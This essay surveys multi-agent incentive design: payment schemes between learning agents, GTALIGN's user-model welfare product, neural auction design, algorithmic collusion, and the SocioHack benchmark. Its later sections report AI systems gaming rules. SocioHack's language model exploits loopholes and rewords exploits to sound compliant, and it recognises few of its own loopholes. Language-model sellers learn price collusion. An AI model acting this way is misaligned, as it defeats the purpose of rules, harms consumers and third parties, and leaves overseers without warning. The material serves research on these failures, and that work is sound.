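The last step uses the chain rule to differentiate through the others' learning. For agent i, it multiplies the effect of i's payments on agent j's updated policy by the effect of that policy on i's earnings, then adds up the results for every j. The calculation doesn't include agent j's welfare, so agent i pays j only if j's response is useful to i.

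This worked well when the agents needed one another. In the game Escape Room, one agent can leave through a door and earn 10 points, but only if another agent gives up a point to pull a lever. Two agents can therefore earn at most 9 points in total. Pairs that could learn to reward each other came close to this, and groups of three came close to their maximum of 8. Ordinary learners finished with negative totals.

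The results were less equal when only one side could pay. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma between a paying agent and an ordinary learner, the paying agent learned to defect while paying its partner to cooperate. Without counting the payments, the payer got close to 0 points a round and its partner close to −3, whereas each would have gotten −2 if both had defected.

Whether the partner was exploited depends on what the payments were worth. Cooperating always lowered its score by 1 point in this game, so it needed a payment of just over 1 to gain from cooperating. If that payment counted at face value, the partner would end up slightly better off than under mutual defection, although the payer would still take most of the benefit. But the payer gave up nothing in this experiment, because the researchers did not count its payments against it. In Cleanup, where one agent cleaned and the other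 collected nearly all the apples, training counted only a ten-thousandth of the payments against the payer. Kong and colleagues object that such payments are new points added to the game instead of a share of the payer's earnings. If the points stood for money, somebody would have to supply the extra.

An agent that receives rewards from another agent can also exploit it. In tests with scripted partners, a Cleanup agent at several points in training gave much larger rewards for successful cleaning than for firing the cleaning beam and missing. Late in training, it started rewarding misses too, probably because the partner it trained with had stopped missing and it had lost the ability to tell the difference. A partner that noticed could have collected rewards without cleaning anything.

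Yang and colleagues say they do not know how to prevent an agent from misusing its incentive function to exploit others. They also assume that agents cannot refuse a payment. Chelărescu gives an example from Harvest, where an agent with unlimited funds could pay the others to explore less of the map, then keep most of the apples for itself. His list of open problems includes letting agents refuse payments from a giver with a bad reputation. But the right to refuse would do little for an agent that maximises everything it receives, because accepting a payment always adds to its score. To benefit from refusing, it would need to judge the offer by its effect on the agent's earnings from the game.

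### Helping those who help

Later methods try to protect generous agents by making their generosity depend on how others treat them. The Reciprocators designed by Zhou and colleagues do this without payments. A Reciprocator estimates how much another agent's action raised or lowered its expected future reward, compared with that agent's usual behaviour. It also estimates its own effect on the other agent in the same way, and keeps a running balance:

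new balance = old balance + other's effect on it − its effect on other

The agent then receives an extra reward equal to the old balance times its latest effect on the other agent. If the balance is 2 because the other agent has been helpful, an action that helps that agent by 1.5 earns 3 extra points, and one that harms it by 1.5 loses 3. If the balance is −2, the harmful action earns the 3 points instead. Returning a favour or retaliating moves the balance back towards zero, which limits how long the agent keeps doing it.

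The researchers tested this against Model-Free Opponent Shaping (MFOS), a method that practises over many training runs how to influence a learning opponent. The figures are average points in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where steady cooperation by both players is worth −1 and steady defection −2:

| Players | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner and ordinary learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
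| Ordinary learner and MFOS | −1.88 | −0.65 |
| Reciprocator and MFOS | −1.06 | −0.98 |
| Reciprocator and ordinary learner | −1.03 | −1.06 |

MFOS still outscored the Reciprocator, but by 0.08 points instead of 1.23. The Reciprocator's protection came from a reward for retaliating when the other agent behaves badly, not from any concern for total welfare.

This protection relies on comparing an action with what the agent usually does, so once a partner always cooperates, its cooperation no longer counts as a favour. In a version of the game played out move by move, the Reciprocator's extra reward faded as its partner became predictable. It then exploited the partner until the harm it was doing and the partner's own defections brought the extra reward back. The Reciprocator returned to cooperation, and the cycle repeated. The Reciprocators also had access to every agent's rewards, which rival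 companies would be unlikely to share.

Kong and colleagues designed an agent called LASE that gives other agents part of its own reward, so the giver loses as much as the receiver gains. The share for another agent depends on how much that agent's latest action raised LASE's expected reward above what LASE had predicted. When four LASE agents played Cleanup, one did all the cleaning and relied on gifts from the other three. Their rewards after gifts had an equality score of about 0.80, compared with about 0.50 for four agents rewarded with the group's total, although the group-rewarded agents collected more apples overall. Among scripted partners, LASE gave more to one that always cleaned than to one that never did.

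Taken literally, LASE's formula would give nothing to a partner whose help it could predict perfectly, so the scripted cleaner probably benefited from imperfect predictions. An agent might even earn larger gifts by occasionally being unhelpful. Gifts go only to agents that have been useful to the giver, so an agent with nothing to offer would receive none. Reciprocity can protect a generous agent from free riders, but it is a poor substitute for a welfare term in protecting the weakest participants.

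### Multiplying the user's welfare by the model's

Similar questions arise when a language model answers a person. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GTALIGN*, treat the conversation as a game between user and model. Their model learns to write out a table of payoffs for both sides, choose the kind of reply with the best joint payoff, and then answer. For example, it might answer a vague question directly or ask what the user meant. The training reward is

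W = √(U × L)

where U is the user's welfare and L the model's, both between 0 and 1. If either is zero, so is the reward. If U is 0.9 and L is 0.1, their average is 0.5 but W is only 0.3, so the model gains most by improving whichever side is doing worse.

As with other products of payoffs, a gain for one side can still make up for a loss to the other. W is 0.6 whether both sides have 0.6 or the user has 0.4 and the model has 0.9.

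The product offers some protection against inflated claims. Suppose a short answer gives the user 0.8 and the model 0.4, while a long answer gives the user 0.5 and the model 0.6. The short answer wins under both the sum and the product. If a provider doubles all of the model's payoffs, the long answer wins under the sum, by 1.7 to 1.6, but the short answer still wins under the product because both products double. If the provider instead adds 0.2 to the model's payoff for the long answer alone, perhaps because it charges by length, the long answer wins under the product as well.

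The choice of components for U and L therefore matters a great deal. In U, Zhu and colleagues gave a weight of 0.5 to answer quality, 0.2 to suitable length, and 0.3 to short reasoning, which reduces users' waiting time. In L, they gave 0.4 to quality, 0.2 to length, and 0.4 to using the prescribed format and writing a good payoff table. The format and table are the researchers' requirements and have little to do with anyone's welfare, though they may be useful. A reply that served the user perfectly could lose up to 0.4 of its "model welfare" by omitting them.

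The team trained a small language model with four different rewards and measured U on four kinds of task:

| Training reward | Maths | Writing | Ambiguous questions | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's welfare only | 0.303 | 0.261 | 0.561 | 0.531 |
| Average of the two | 0.292 | 0.397 | 0.618 | 0.620 |
| Product | 0.417 | 0.465 | 0.656 | 0.622 |
| User's welfare only | 0.378 | 0.472 | 0.735 | 0.751 |

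Users did better on every task when the reward was the product of their welfare and the model's than when it was the average, though only barely on safety. This supports the claim that the product protects the side that is doing worse, which was usually the user. But on ambiguous questions and safety, users scored clearly higher when the reward left out the model's welfare.

The safety results also show that these scores can be misleading. The model trained only on user welfare responded to harmful requests with a safe alternative 64% of the time, compared with 98% for the model trained on the product. The first model still got the higher user-welfare score, because half of that score was for brevity and speed. The scoring also counts turning down a harmful request as good for the user who made it, although this often protects third parties, whose welfare isn't scored separately.

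Another weakness was that the model sometimes gave both sides identical payoffs for every option during training, which left no conflict to resolve. The researchers then rewarded tables in which the payoffs differed. They also varied the welfare weights by 0.1 and concluded that their choice was stable. But two pairs of runs with identical weights for user welfare still differed by two to three percentage points, which was at least as large as most of the differences they were looking for. Changing the weights also could not show whether they had left out something users care about.

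In a small study, three people gave answers from the product-trained model an average rating of 4.15 out of 5, compared with 3.73 for a version trained only to imitate good examples. Their ratings correlated with W, which suggests that W measures something people value. They did not rate the model trained only on user welfare, so we can't tell from the study whether including the model's welfare made users happier.

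A provider can also change the model's behaviour without retraining it, by pausing the model after it has written its payoff table, editing the numbers and letting it continue. The researchers used this to switch between pricing plans, since a provider that charges a flat fee saves money on short replies and one that charges by length earns more from long ones. They warn that a provider could also use it to put its profits ahead of its users. They see multiplying the payoffs and writing them down where somebody can check them as safeguards. But the model would multiply the edited numbers, and the user receives only the final answer, so the check depends on the provider letting an outsider see the table both before and after the edit.

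## Learned auctions: a welfare goal compared with a truthfulness constraint

For decades, auction designers have dealt with participants who misreport what they want, mostly by choosing payments that make lying unprofitable. Since 2017, researchers have also trained neural networks to design auctions, usually with the seller's revenue as the objective and truthfulness as a separate requirement. This makes it fairly easy to tell whether a protection comes from the objective or the requirement.

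### One painting and two bidders

Ana values a painting at 100 and Ben values it at 80. Total welfare is highest if Ana gets it. The planner can't observe these values, so it asks both of them and gives the painting to whoever reports the higher number. If Ana is honest, Ben can gain 80 by reporting 101. Ana then has a reason to report more, and soon both report the highest number allowed. The planner has to toss a coin, and expected welfare drops from 100 to 90.

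A second-price auction also gives the painting to whoever reports the higher value, but the winner pays the other bidder's report. If Ana reports 100, Ben's options look like this:

| Ben reports | Winner | Price | Ana's gain | Ben's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 (the truth) | Ana | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| 95 | Ana | 95 | 5 | 0 |
| 101 | Ben | 100 | 0 | −20 |

Ben has no reason to lie, since he can win only by paying 100 for a painting worth 80 to him. Ana has no reason to lie either, since any report above 80 gets her the painting for 80 and any report below 80 loses it. A bidder's report affects whether they win but not the price they pay if they do, so reporting their true value is the best strategy whatever the other bidder does.

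This reasoning assumes that bidders care only about their own payoffs. Ben loses nothing by reporting 95, but it costs Ana 15, and an envious agent like those in the apple-gathering games might well do that.

Both procedures aim for the same welfare and choose the winner in the same way, so only the payment protects against exaggeration. A planner trained on a welfare reward might learn to charge this payment, but only under some conditions. If the bidders in training are honest, total welfare is 100 with or without the payment, because the payment only moves 80 from Ana to the seller. If the bidders have learned to exaggerate, the payment raises total welfare from 90 to 100, so the reward favors charging it. But if the reward counts only the bidders' payoffs, the coin toss scores 90 and the second-price auction scores 20, so the planner would score higher without the payment.

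### How RegretNet learns an auction

In 1981, the economist Roger Myerson worked out the truthful auction that earns the most revenue from a single item. For several items and several bidders, economists have found exact solutions only in special cases. *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (Dütting, Feng and colleagues, 2017) therefore introduced RegretNet, which learns an auction from hundreds of thousands of randomly drawn examples of what bidders might want.

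RegretNet has two neural networks that both receive all the bids. The allocation network gives each bidder a probability of winning each item, and the probabilities for an item can't add up to more than 1. The payment network gives each bidder a fraction between 0 and 1, and the bidder pays that fraction of the reported value of their expected winnings. These hard constraints keep the auction from overselling an item or charging honest bidders more than their expected winnings are worth to them.

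Truthfulness is different, because nothing in these networks guarantees it. The training instead measures how far the auction falls short, using each bidder's regret:

regret = payoff from the best possible report − payoff from the truthful report

The other bidders' reports stay fixed in this calculation. If honesty earns a bidder 0.30 and the best lie earns 0.32, the regret is 0.02. The network learns by reducing

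loss = −revenue + Σ λᵢ × regretᵢ + (ρ/2) × (Σ regretᵢ)²

where λᵢ and ρ set the size of the penalty for regret. Training repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch of bidders' true values.
2. For each bidder, start with a trial lie and adjust it 25 times in the direction that raises that bidder's payoff.
3. Adjust the two networks to reduce the loss, given these lies.
4. After every hundred batches, raise each λᵢ by ρ times the regret found for that bidder.

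The last step raises the planner's penalty for regret as long as bidders can gain by lying. At any given moment, though, the network can still trade some truthfulness for revenue. If λ is 5, a change that adds 0.02 to revenue and 0.003 to one bidder's regret reduces the loss by about 0.005, so the network learns to make it. The penalty also grows slowly once regret is small. If ρ is 1 and the search finds a regret of 0.001, the update adds only 0.001 to λ. *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (2022) points out that the starting values of λ and ρ control the trade-off between revenue and regret, so the designers' settings partly determine how truthful the auction is.

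### Lies that the search can miss

With one bidder and two items, each worth between 0 and 1 to the bidder, RegretNet earned an average of 0.554. The best truthful auction earns 0.550, so RegretNet's small advantage came from not being quite truthful. With two bidders and two items, RegretNet earned 0.878, while the best of the truthful auctions Dütting and colleagues compared it with earned 0.862. Average regret was below 0.001 in both cases. To measure it, the team searched for profitable lies much harder than in training, making 2,000 adjustments from each of 1,000 starting lies.

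A numerical search can find only a lower limit on regret, because it may stop at a lie that is more profitable than similar lies but not the most profitable overall. If one lie gains 0.01 and a very different one gains 0.10, with less profitable lies in between, a search that starts near the first may never find the second. Lies that the search misses add nothing to the loss, so training does nothing to remove them.

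Curry, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks*, measured how much regret such searches miss. They modified RegretNet so that integer programming, which can prove that an answer is optimal, could find the most profitable lie. In one auction with two bidders and two items, the ordinary search found an average regret of 0.009 for the first bidder, when the true average was 0.014. Across their networks, the search typically found only 60 to 80% of the true regret. The modified networks performed somewhat worse than the originals, so the exact proportion may differ for the originals. Each proof also covers only one bidder and one set of true values, and took an average of 14 seconds in the two-bidder, two-item auction, so checking every possible case this way is impractical.

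Low average regret can also hide a few cases of high regret. Curry and colleagues found a few cases with regret of about 0.1. If one case in 200 had a regret of 0.1 and the rest had none, the average would be only 0.0005. The designers of RegretNet acknowledge in *Machine Learning for Optimal Economic Design* (2019) that some bidders may still have a large incentive to lie when average regret is small.

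A bidder's most profitable lie can also be far from the truth even when it gains the bidder very little. This matters because RegretNet's revenue figures assume that everybody bids honestly. The 2025 survey *Automated Mechanism Design*, by Curry, Fan and colleagues, warns that a small violation of truthfulness may cause a much larger change in how people bid. Bidders who know how to exploit the auction would gain an advantage over sincere ones, as strategic parents did in Boston's school assignment system.

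### Auctions that are truthful by construction

Designers can avoid the search for lies by training only within a family of auctions that are all truthful. The best-known family is the affine maximizers, which give each bidder i a weight wᵢ and each possible outcome a bonus, called a boost. The auction chooses the outcome with the highest value of

Σ wᵢ × (bidder i's reported value for the outcome) + boost

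Each bidder then pays the amount by which their presence reduces the rest of this total, divided by their own weight. With equal weights and no boosts, this is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, which generalises the second-price auction to many items.

Suppose Ben's weight is 1.5 and Ana's is 1. Ben's report of 80 then counts as 120 and beats Ana's 100, and he pays 100 / 1.5, or about 67. Neither can gain by lying, because any report above 67 would have won Ben the painting at the same price, and Ana could win only by paying 120 for a painting worth 100 to her. However, the painting goes to the person who values it less. Boosts can act as a minimum price. If the weights are equal and the outcome where nobody gets the painting has a boost of 90, Ana wins and pays 90 instead of 80.

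Training can adjust the weights and boosts freely, because the auction is truthful at every setting. *Automated Design of Affine Maximizer Mechanisms in Dynamic Settings* (Curry, Thoma and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to mechanisms that make a series of decisions after participants report their preferences once. The drawback is that many truthful auctions are not affine maximizers. Kevin Roberts proved that affine maximizers are the only truthful option when there are at least three outcomes and participants can value them in any way. In most auctions, bidders' preferences are more limited, so better rules may exist.

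A more flexible approach gives each bidder a menu of bundles and prices that depends only on the other bidders' reports. The auction then picks the best option for each bidder based on that bidder's own report. A lie can't change the bidder's menu, so it can't get them a better option. But the auction may pick options that give the same item to two bidders. Reducing their shares afterwards would remove the protection against lying, because a bidder's report affects what is picked for the others, which would then affect the bidder's own share.

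Wang, Jiang and Parkes (2024), in *GemNet*, solved this in two stages. A neural network first learns the menus, with a penalty for overselling. After training, an optimisation program raises prices wherever the bidders' favourite options would still conflict. It checks a grid of possible values and leaves a safety margin large enough to cover the gaps between grid points. The penalty therefore only makes the repair easier, and the final guarantee comes from the repair. This table shows average revenue when each bidder values each item at between 0 and 1:

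| Method | Exactly truthful? | 2 bidders, 2 items | 3 bidders, 5 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | yes | 0.667 | 2.500 |
| Myerson's auction for each item | yes | 0.833 | 2.657 |
| Learned affine maximizer | yes | 0.863 | 2.801 |
| GemNet | yes | 0.878 | 3.124 |
| RegretNet or its successor RegretFormer | no | 0.908 | 2.651 |

GemNet earned about 3% less than the approximately truthful networks in the smaller auction but 18% more in the larger one, so guaranteeing truthfulness doesn't necessarily reduce revenue. *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design* (Jiang, Parkes and Wang, 2026) calculates an upper limit on what any truthful auction can earn in the smaller setting. The limit is within 1.8% of GemNet's revenue, or no more than about 0.894. The other networks earned 0.908, so part of their lead was possible only because they aren't fully truthful.

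GemNet gives up some generality. It handles only bidders who value items separately or want a single item, and the number of price repairs grows exponentially with the number of bidders and items. Even with two bidders and two items, the simplest version of the repair required solving 10,000 optimisation problems that took hours each. Shortcuts reduced this to about 3,500 problems that took roughly a second each.

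An auction for a single item can also be exactly truthful while giving up little revenue. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (Guo, Liu and Conitzer, 2026) studied bidders whose values are related, for example because they all depend on the same resale price. If a winner who raises their bid always still wins, the auction can be made truthful by charging the winner the lowest bid that would still have won. The team trained very small networks, used integer programming to look for violations of this condition, and repaired any that remained. Average revenue came within 0.26% of an unattainable upper limit, compared with 2.7% for an exactly truthful version of RegretNet.

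Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms*, are less optimistic about guarantees. They argue that built-in structure often reduces revenue and that formal verification is difficult for large networks. They examine finished networks by turning internal features up or down and measuring the effects on revenue, welfare and the gain from lying. This may help explain why an auction rewards certain lies, but they still estimate the gain by numerical search, which can't prove that no profitable lie exists even when it finds none.

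### What truthfulness leaves to the objective

A truthful auction can still leave bidders with little. In the auction with two bidders and two items, VCG always gives each item to the bidder who values it more. On average, the items are worth 1.333 in total to the winners, the seller collects 0.667 and the bidders keep the other 0.667. Myerson's auction adds a minimum price of 0.5 for each item, so each item goes unsold a quarter of the time. The seller's revenue rises to 0.833, but total welfare falls to 1.167 and the bidders keep only 0.333, half as much as under VCG. Both auctions are exactly truthful, but bidders keep less in Myerson's because it maximises revenue instead of welfare.

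Truthfulness therefore can't replace a welfare objective, but it can work alongside one. *MenuNet* (2026) applies the menu approach to assigning students to schools. Each student's menu is a set of probabilities that depends on the other students' preferences, the schools' priorities and the number of places, but not on the student's own report. The designers can therefore train the network for any system-wide goal without giving students a reason to lie, although a poorly chosen goal could still produce bad assignments.

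The two aims conflict more when payments are impossible, as when a company divides computing time among its own teams. Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Payment-Free Resource Allocation Mechanisms*, measured welfare as the product of the participants' payoffs. Without payments, no rule can both maximise this product and be completely truthful. In one example, a rule that maximised it let a participant gain up to 17% by understating how much it cared about one resource. An older, exactly truthful rule prevents such gains by withholding resources, but it guarantees participants only about 37% of what the welfare-maximising rule would give them.

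The team trained a network to maximise the same welfare measure while keeping the average gain from lying below a limit. The network could also withhold resources if this helped. Results for two participants and two resources were as follows:

| Rule | Welfare | Average gain from lying | Resources handed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises welfare | 0.0800 | 0.0037 | 56.6% |
| Exactly truthful | 0.0222 | 0 | 26.2% |
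| Learned, with a limit on gains from lying | 0.0724 | 0.0004 | 55.0% |

The learned rule removed 89% of the average gain from lying and lost about 10% of the welfare. It did almost as well when the training data came from participants who had misreported their preferences to exploit the welfare-maximising rule. This is good evidence that a limit on gaming gives protection that a welfare score lacks, and that the loss of welfare can be modest. But the limit applies to the average gain, so, like RegretNet's penalty, it could leave a few participants with much more to gain from lying.

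### Secret deals and false names

Bidders can still exploit a truthful auction by working together. In the second-price auction, Ana could pay Ben 10 to report zero. She would then get the painting for nothing and gain 90 instead of 20, Ben would gain 10 instead of nothing, and the seller would lose 80. Ben couldn't profit by breaking the deal, because he would still have to pay 100 to outbid Ana. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays their own bid, Ana would have to bid low to benefit, so Ben could cheat her by outbidding her. RegretNet's training doesn't address such deals, since it changes only one bidder's report at a time.

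One person can also pretend to be several bidders. Suppose a VCG auction sells two neighbouring plots of land. Ana values the pair at 10, Ben values it at 8, and neither has any use for a single plot. If both bid honestly, Ana wins and pays 8. But Ben could register under two names, with one bidding 9 for the north plot and the other bidding 9 for the south plot. These bids total 18, so Ben would get both plots. Each false bidder would pay 1, because the other bidders' reported value would be 10 without it and is 9 with it. Ben would get land worth 8 to him for 2, leaving the seller and Ana both worse off.

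In a second-price auction for one item, false names don't help a buyer, but they can help a dishonest seller. A fake bid of 99 for the painting would raise Ana's price from 80 to 99. Neither more accurate welfare weights nor a lower regret score would prevent any of these tricks. Designers would need other measures, such as checking identities and keeping the seller from bidding.

### Bidders that learn to keep prices low

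Bidding programs can learn to collude without making an agreement. Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, tested this with Q-learning, a method in which a program estimates from experience how well each possible bid pays. Two such programs, with the same constant value for an item, competed in a long series of auctions. They learned to bid about as theory predicts for honest competitors in second-price auctions, but settled on low bids in first-price auctions, where the seller earned much less.

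The payment rule can affect whether low bids last. Suppose an item is worth 100 to each of two bidders, and both bid 20. Each wins half the time and earns 40 per auction on average. In a first-price auction, a bidder that tries 21 wins every time and earns 79, but one that tries 70 earns only 30. Only bids from 21 to 59 improve on 40. In a second-price auction, any higher bid wins the item for 20 and earns 80. A program that tries bids at random is therefore more likely to find that a higher bid earns more here, so low bids are harder to sustain.

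The second-price rule thus works better with these learning programs, although it is more vulnerable to deliberate collusion. Banchio and Skrzypacz also found that bids in first-price auctions became highly competitive when they told each program the lowest bid that would have won. The programs could then work out what every other bid would have earned and update all their estimates at once. The payment rule and the bidders' goals stayed the same, so the improvement came from the extra information.

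*Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) stresses that the loss of revenue appeared with specific versions of Q-learning, so other learning methods may behave differently. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) found that language-model sellers learned to charge above competitive prices, and reported similar results in auctions. Bidders in its first-price auctions already saw the lowest bid that would have won, so disclosing that bid may not be enough of a remedy for language models.

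### A platform that learns rules against collusion

Brero, Mibuari and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms*, trained a planner to protect shoppers from pricing programs that learn to keep prices high. The planner controls an online shop's "buy box", the part of a product page that promotes particular sellers' offers. It sets rules for which offers shoppers see, and the sellers learn how to price under those rules. The planner's reward depends on the shoppers' welfare.

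Control over display is powerful because it changes what a seller gains by cutting its price. Suppose two sellers have costs of 10 per item, charge 18, and share 100 customers equally, so each makes 400. If shoppers see both offers and one seller's cut to 17 attracts only five more customers, that seller makes 385, less than before. If the page shows only the cheapest offer, the same cut attracts all 100 customers and the seller makes 700. Programs that learn over many rounds may still find ways to punish price cuts, so the team trained the planner against learning sellers rather than relying on this calculation.

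The learned rules prevented collusion and kept shoppers' welfare high, and they still worked when sellers behaved differently or had costs outside the training range. This is one of the better results for objective engineering, since a welfare reward led the planner to rules that protected shoppers from exploitation by sellers. A truthfulness constraint would not have helped, because the sellers were choosing high prices, not misreporting private information. Besides the welfare reward, the planner needed control over what shoppers saw and training partners that had learned to collude. The reward counted only shoppers' welfare, so it gave sellers no direct protection against a rule that hid their offers unfairly.

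## SocioHack: language models that find loopholes in written rules

The planner that protected online shoppers wrote its own rules and tested them on sellers that kept learning. Legislators and regulators mostly write rules by hand, and the people and companies subject to them learn how to respond afterwards. In 2026, researchers from King's College London, Fudan University and the Alan Turing Institute built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems, to test how well such rules work when the participant is a language model trained to gain as much from them as it can.

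### A regulation as a reward

A regulation works much like a reward function. It attaches benefits or penalties to outcomes that officials can measure, sets thresholds and lists exceptions, but it usually leaves part of its purpose unstated. Suppose a government funds schools according to their graduation rates, and 80 of a school's 100 students will graduate. If the school persuades 15 of the weakest students to leave before their final exams, its rate rises from 80% to 94% (80 out of 85), although it hasn't taught anybody anything more. The school has obeyed the rule, but the calculation doesn't measure the rule's purpose, which is to educate children.

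The SocioHack team calls it "societal hacking" when a trained model finds strategies like this, which comply with the rules but defeat their purpose. Clark (2026) remarks in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 460* that everyone else would call it gaming the system. The AI Economist's agents also gamed the system when they shifted income between tax years, but they had only a short table of tax rates to work with. SocioHack's participant reads rules and writes plans in ordinary English.

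### Seventy-two rule systems and a simulated institution

The thirty-two historical environments reproduce real rules as they stood before amendments closed a known loophole. The rules cover subjects including insider trading, bankruptcy, airline tickets, credit-card points and the salary cap in professional basketball. The researchers removed the amendments and kept them as an answer key.

Another 20 environments are synthetic. A language model wrote them from a human-written example, and human annotators checked them. Each contains a planted loophole of one or two common types, such as a threshold that people can stay just below. The last 20 keep the rules and loopholes of the synthetic ones but move them to invented worlds, where a hospital becomes a "restoration sanctum". This prevents a model from doing well by remembering a scandal at a real institution.

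In each environment, the model sees some background, its role, a task, a list of point values and the constraints currently in force. A social-media environment, for example, gives 1 point for every 1,000 views and deducts 100 if the platform suspends the account. The instructions ask for a high score and don't mention loopholes. The model also can't see the formulas that determine how its actions turn out. Training then repeats these steps:

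1. The model writes six plans.
2. A second language model, acting as the institution, decides which actions each plan amounts to, estimates what would happen and adds up the points.
3. Training makes the model more likely to write plans like the ones that scored well.
4. When a plan succeeds by exploiting a loophole, the second model writes a patch, which is a new constraint meant to close the loophole. The participant sees the patch in the next round.

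The main experiments ran for ten rounds, or 60 plans per environment. The participant was Qwen3-30B, a fairly small model from 2025 whose weights anyone can download.

### What training added

The main measure is recall, the share of amendments in the answer key for which the model found the matching loophole. With training, recall reached 61.25% in the historical environments. Precision, the share of the model's strategies that matched a real amendment, was 90.85%. In one airline environment, a single plan matched nine of the ten amendments. It combined several known ways of exploiting ticket prices with precautions against the airline's usual checks.

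The team compared training with three ways of searching for loopholes without changing the model. One simply samples many plans, another keeps prompting the model as the patches accumulate, and the third repeatedly combines and alters the best plans so far. Recall was as follows:

| Method | Historical | Synthetic | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling many plans | 53.75% | 44.15% | **60.60%** |
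| Repeated prompting | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Combining and altering plans | 53.44% | **52.39%** | 59.49% |
| Training | **61.25%** | 51.95% | 52.10% |

Training clearly outperformed plain sampling in the historical environments, but only by 7.5 percentage points, and it did 8.5 points worse than sampling in the fictional ones. The model therefore had most of its loophole-finding ability before SocioHack's training began. Clark is unsurprised by the high scores because he regards the tasks as basically capability tests with some "grey morality" added.

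Some of that ability may come from memory, because regulators closed the historical loopholes in public and the model had probably read about many of them. Memory can't explain the fictional results in the same way, but the loopholes there are simpler because each environment is built around one planted weakness. A transfer test gives better evidence that training teaches a general skill. Models trained only on the historical rules did better in the synthetic and fictional environments than models trained directly on those environments, and the best of several saved versions led by more than 15 points. Reporting only the best version somewhat overstates the method's advantage.

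The result also held for four other open-weight models, most of them smaller, which found between 46% and 52% of the historical loopholes after the same training.

### Patches that change the wording

Patching is the obvious response to a loophole, and SocioHack patches far faster than any legislature. To test whether patching eventually works, SocioHack extended training from 10 rounds to 100 in five historical environments. The airline environment ended with 65 different loopholes and 54 patches, and a drug-patent environment with 64 and 58. Only the basketball salary cap environment had relatively few, with 12 of each.

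Many patches banned the visible form of an exploit but left its mechanism intact. In the school example, if the government banned transfers during the final year, the school could move weak students out a year earlier. If the government banned transfers for poor grades, the school could find other reasons. Both patches are sensible, but the graduation rate would still rise whenever a weak student left. A patch that addresses the mechanism would divide the number of graduates by the number of students who originally enrolled. The rate would then stay at 80% no matter how many of the other 20 students left, though the school could still raise it by admitting students more selectively.

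The patches did lower scores in most of the five environments, where the highest score came early, but later plans often kept the same mechanism and described it in language that sounded more compliant. A regulator might reasonably accept a loophole that is hardly worth using, but a plan's score measures the participant's gain, which may be a poor guide to the harm the plan does to others.

The drug-patent environment can also be compared with real reforms. It is based on the Hatch–Waxman Act, the US law that governs when cheaper copies of brand-name drugs can go on sale. Under the Act, a patent lawsuit can delay approval of a copy for 30 months, and companies could once obtain several such delays for the same copy. SocioHack's earliest patches allowed only one delay per copy, as Congress did in 2003. The next patches dealt with settlements in which a brand-name company pays a rival to stay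 off the market, which the Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenges in 2013. Later patches limited how companies could prolong a drug's protection by making minor changes to it. Bills in Congress would do something similar, but none had become law by 2026.

The model that wrote the patches and the model that found the loopholes had both very likely read about the reforms of 2003 and 2013, so they may not have reproduced decades of legal history from the rules alone. The researchers also picked this environment as a case study and describe the matching order only as a tendency. The later patches are somewhat more interesting because Congress had not yet adopted those reforms, although people had been publicly proposing them for years.

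Real regulators go through similar cycles. The essay *can we rely on law* gives the example of US limits on exports of AI chips to China. Nvidia designed new chips to fit within the 2022 limits, and the government tightened the limits in 2023. Nvidia responded with another chip, and a new licensing scheme followed in 2025.

### Heavier penalties and other defences

SocioHack tested whether heavier penalties would stop the model from exploiting loopholes. It multiplied every penalty in the historical environments by a number λ, from 0 to 20, and left the gains unchanged. Higher penalties delayed the first successful loophole, but the model ended up finding about as many. Even at λ = 20, it found most of the loopholes in the answer key.

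Some invented figures for the social-media environment show why. Suppose one plan breaks a platform rule and gets 100,000 views, worth 100 points, but has a one-in-ten chance of a suspension, which would subtract 100 points. Another plan games the view count within the rules and gets 80,000 views with no risk of suspension.

| Plan | λ = 1 | λ = 5 | λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks a rule | **90** | 50 | −100 |
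| Uses a loophole | 80 | **80** | **80** |

Once λ is above 2, the loophole is the better plan. Raising the penalty further doesn't change the loophole's score, because a loophole is by definition something the rules don't penalize. Heavier penalties can even push a participant from open violations to loopholes, which are harder to spot.

This is fairly direct evidence against one kind of objective engineering, adjusting the weights on harms the designers have already listed. The experiment didn't add new components to the reward. A social-media reward that also counted whether users were glad to have seen a post might have discouraged the second plan, if somebody had thought to include that component and could measure it. But a regulator usually can't add components to a participant's reward. It can fine a company for specified conduct, but the company decides what its model is trained to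 pursue.

Four changes to the training method also did little. The most effective, making the model's choices less random, cut average recall from 70% to 57% in the three environments where the team tried it. It seems to have worked by making the model explore less, which would presumably also make it worse at finding legitimate strategies.

Safety training helped only when the request sounded harmful. The model often refused when the researchers told it outright to hack the system and find a loophole. It almost never refused when they gave it the point values and asked for a high score, though its plans exploited the same kinds of weakness. It also refused the direct request far more often in the synthetic environments than in the fictional ones, even though their loopholes are identical. An earlier study, *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025), avoided high-risk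 scenarios because a model that has learned to be careful about medical questions, for example, may behave differently there.

When asked to review its own strategies, the model flagged only 37% of the loopholes as exploitative. It did best when a strategy used openly legal or ethical language, and it often missed procedural ambiguities and gaps between institutions. When the model fails to recognize a loophole, its developers get no warning from it and may let the strategy into later training.

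### A court can look at the purpose

SocioHack simulates institutions, and its scores depend on a language model that predicts what a plan would achieve and judges which loopholes match which amendments. Human reviewers accepted its predictions about 90% of the time, and its judgments agreed with the final human verdict on 93 of 100 matches. The two people who first labelled each match agreed with each other on only 83, so people can disagree about whether a plan exploits a particular loophole.

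The participant may instead have learned to fool the simulator without exploiting the rules. To test this, the team showed the participant two of its own plans and asked which would score higher. It was right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. This is some evidence that it hadn't learned to fool the simulator, although training can shape a model's behaviour in ways the model can't report.

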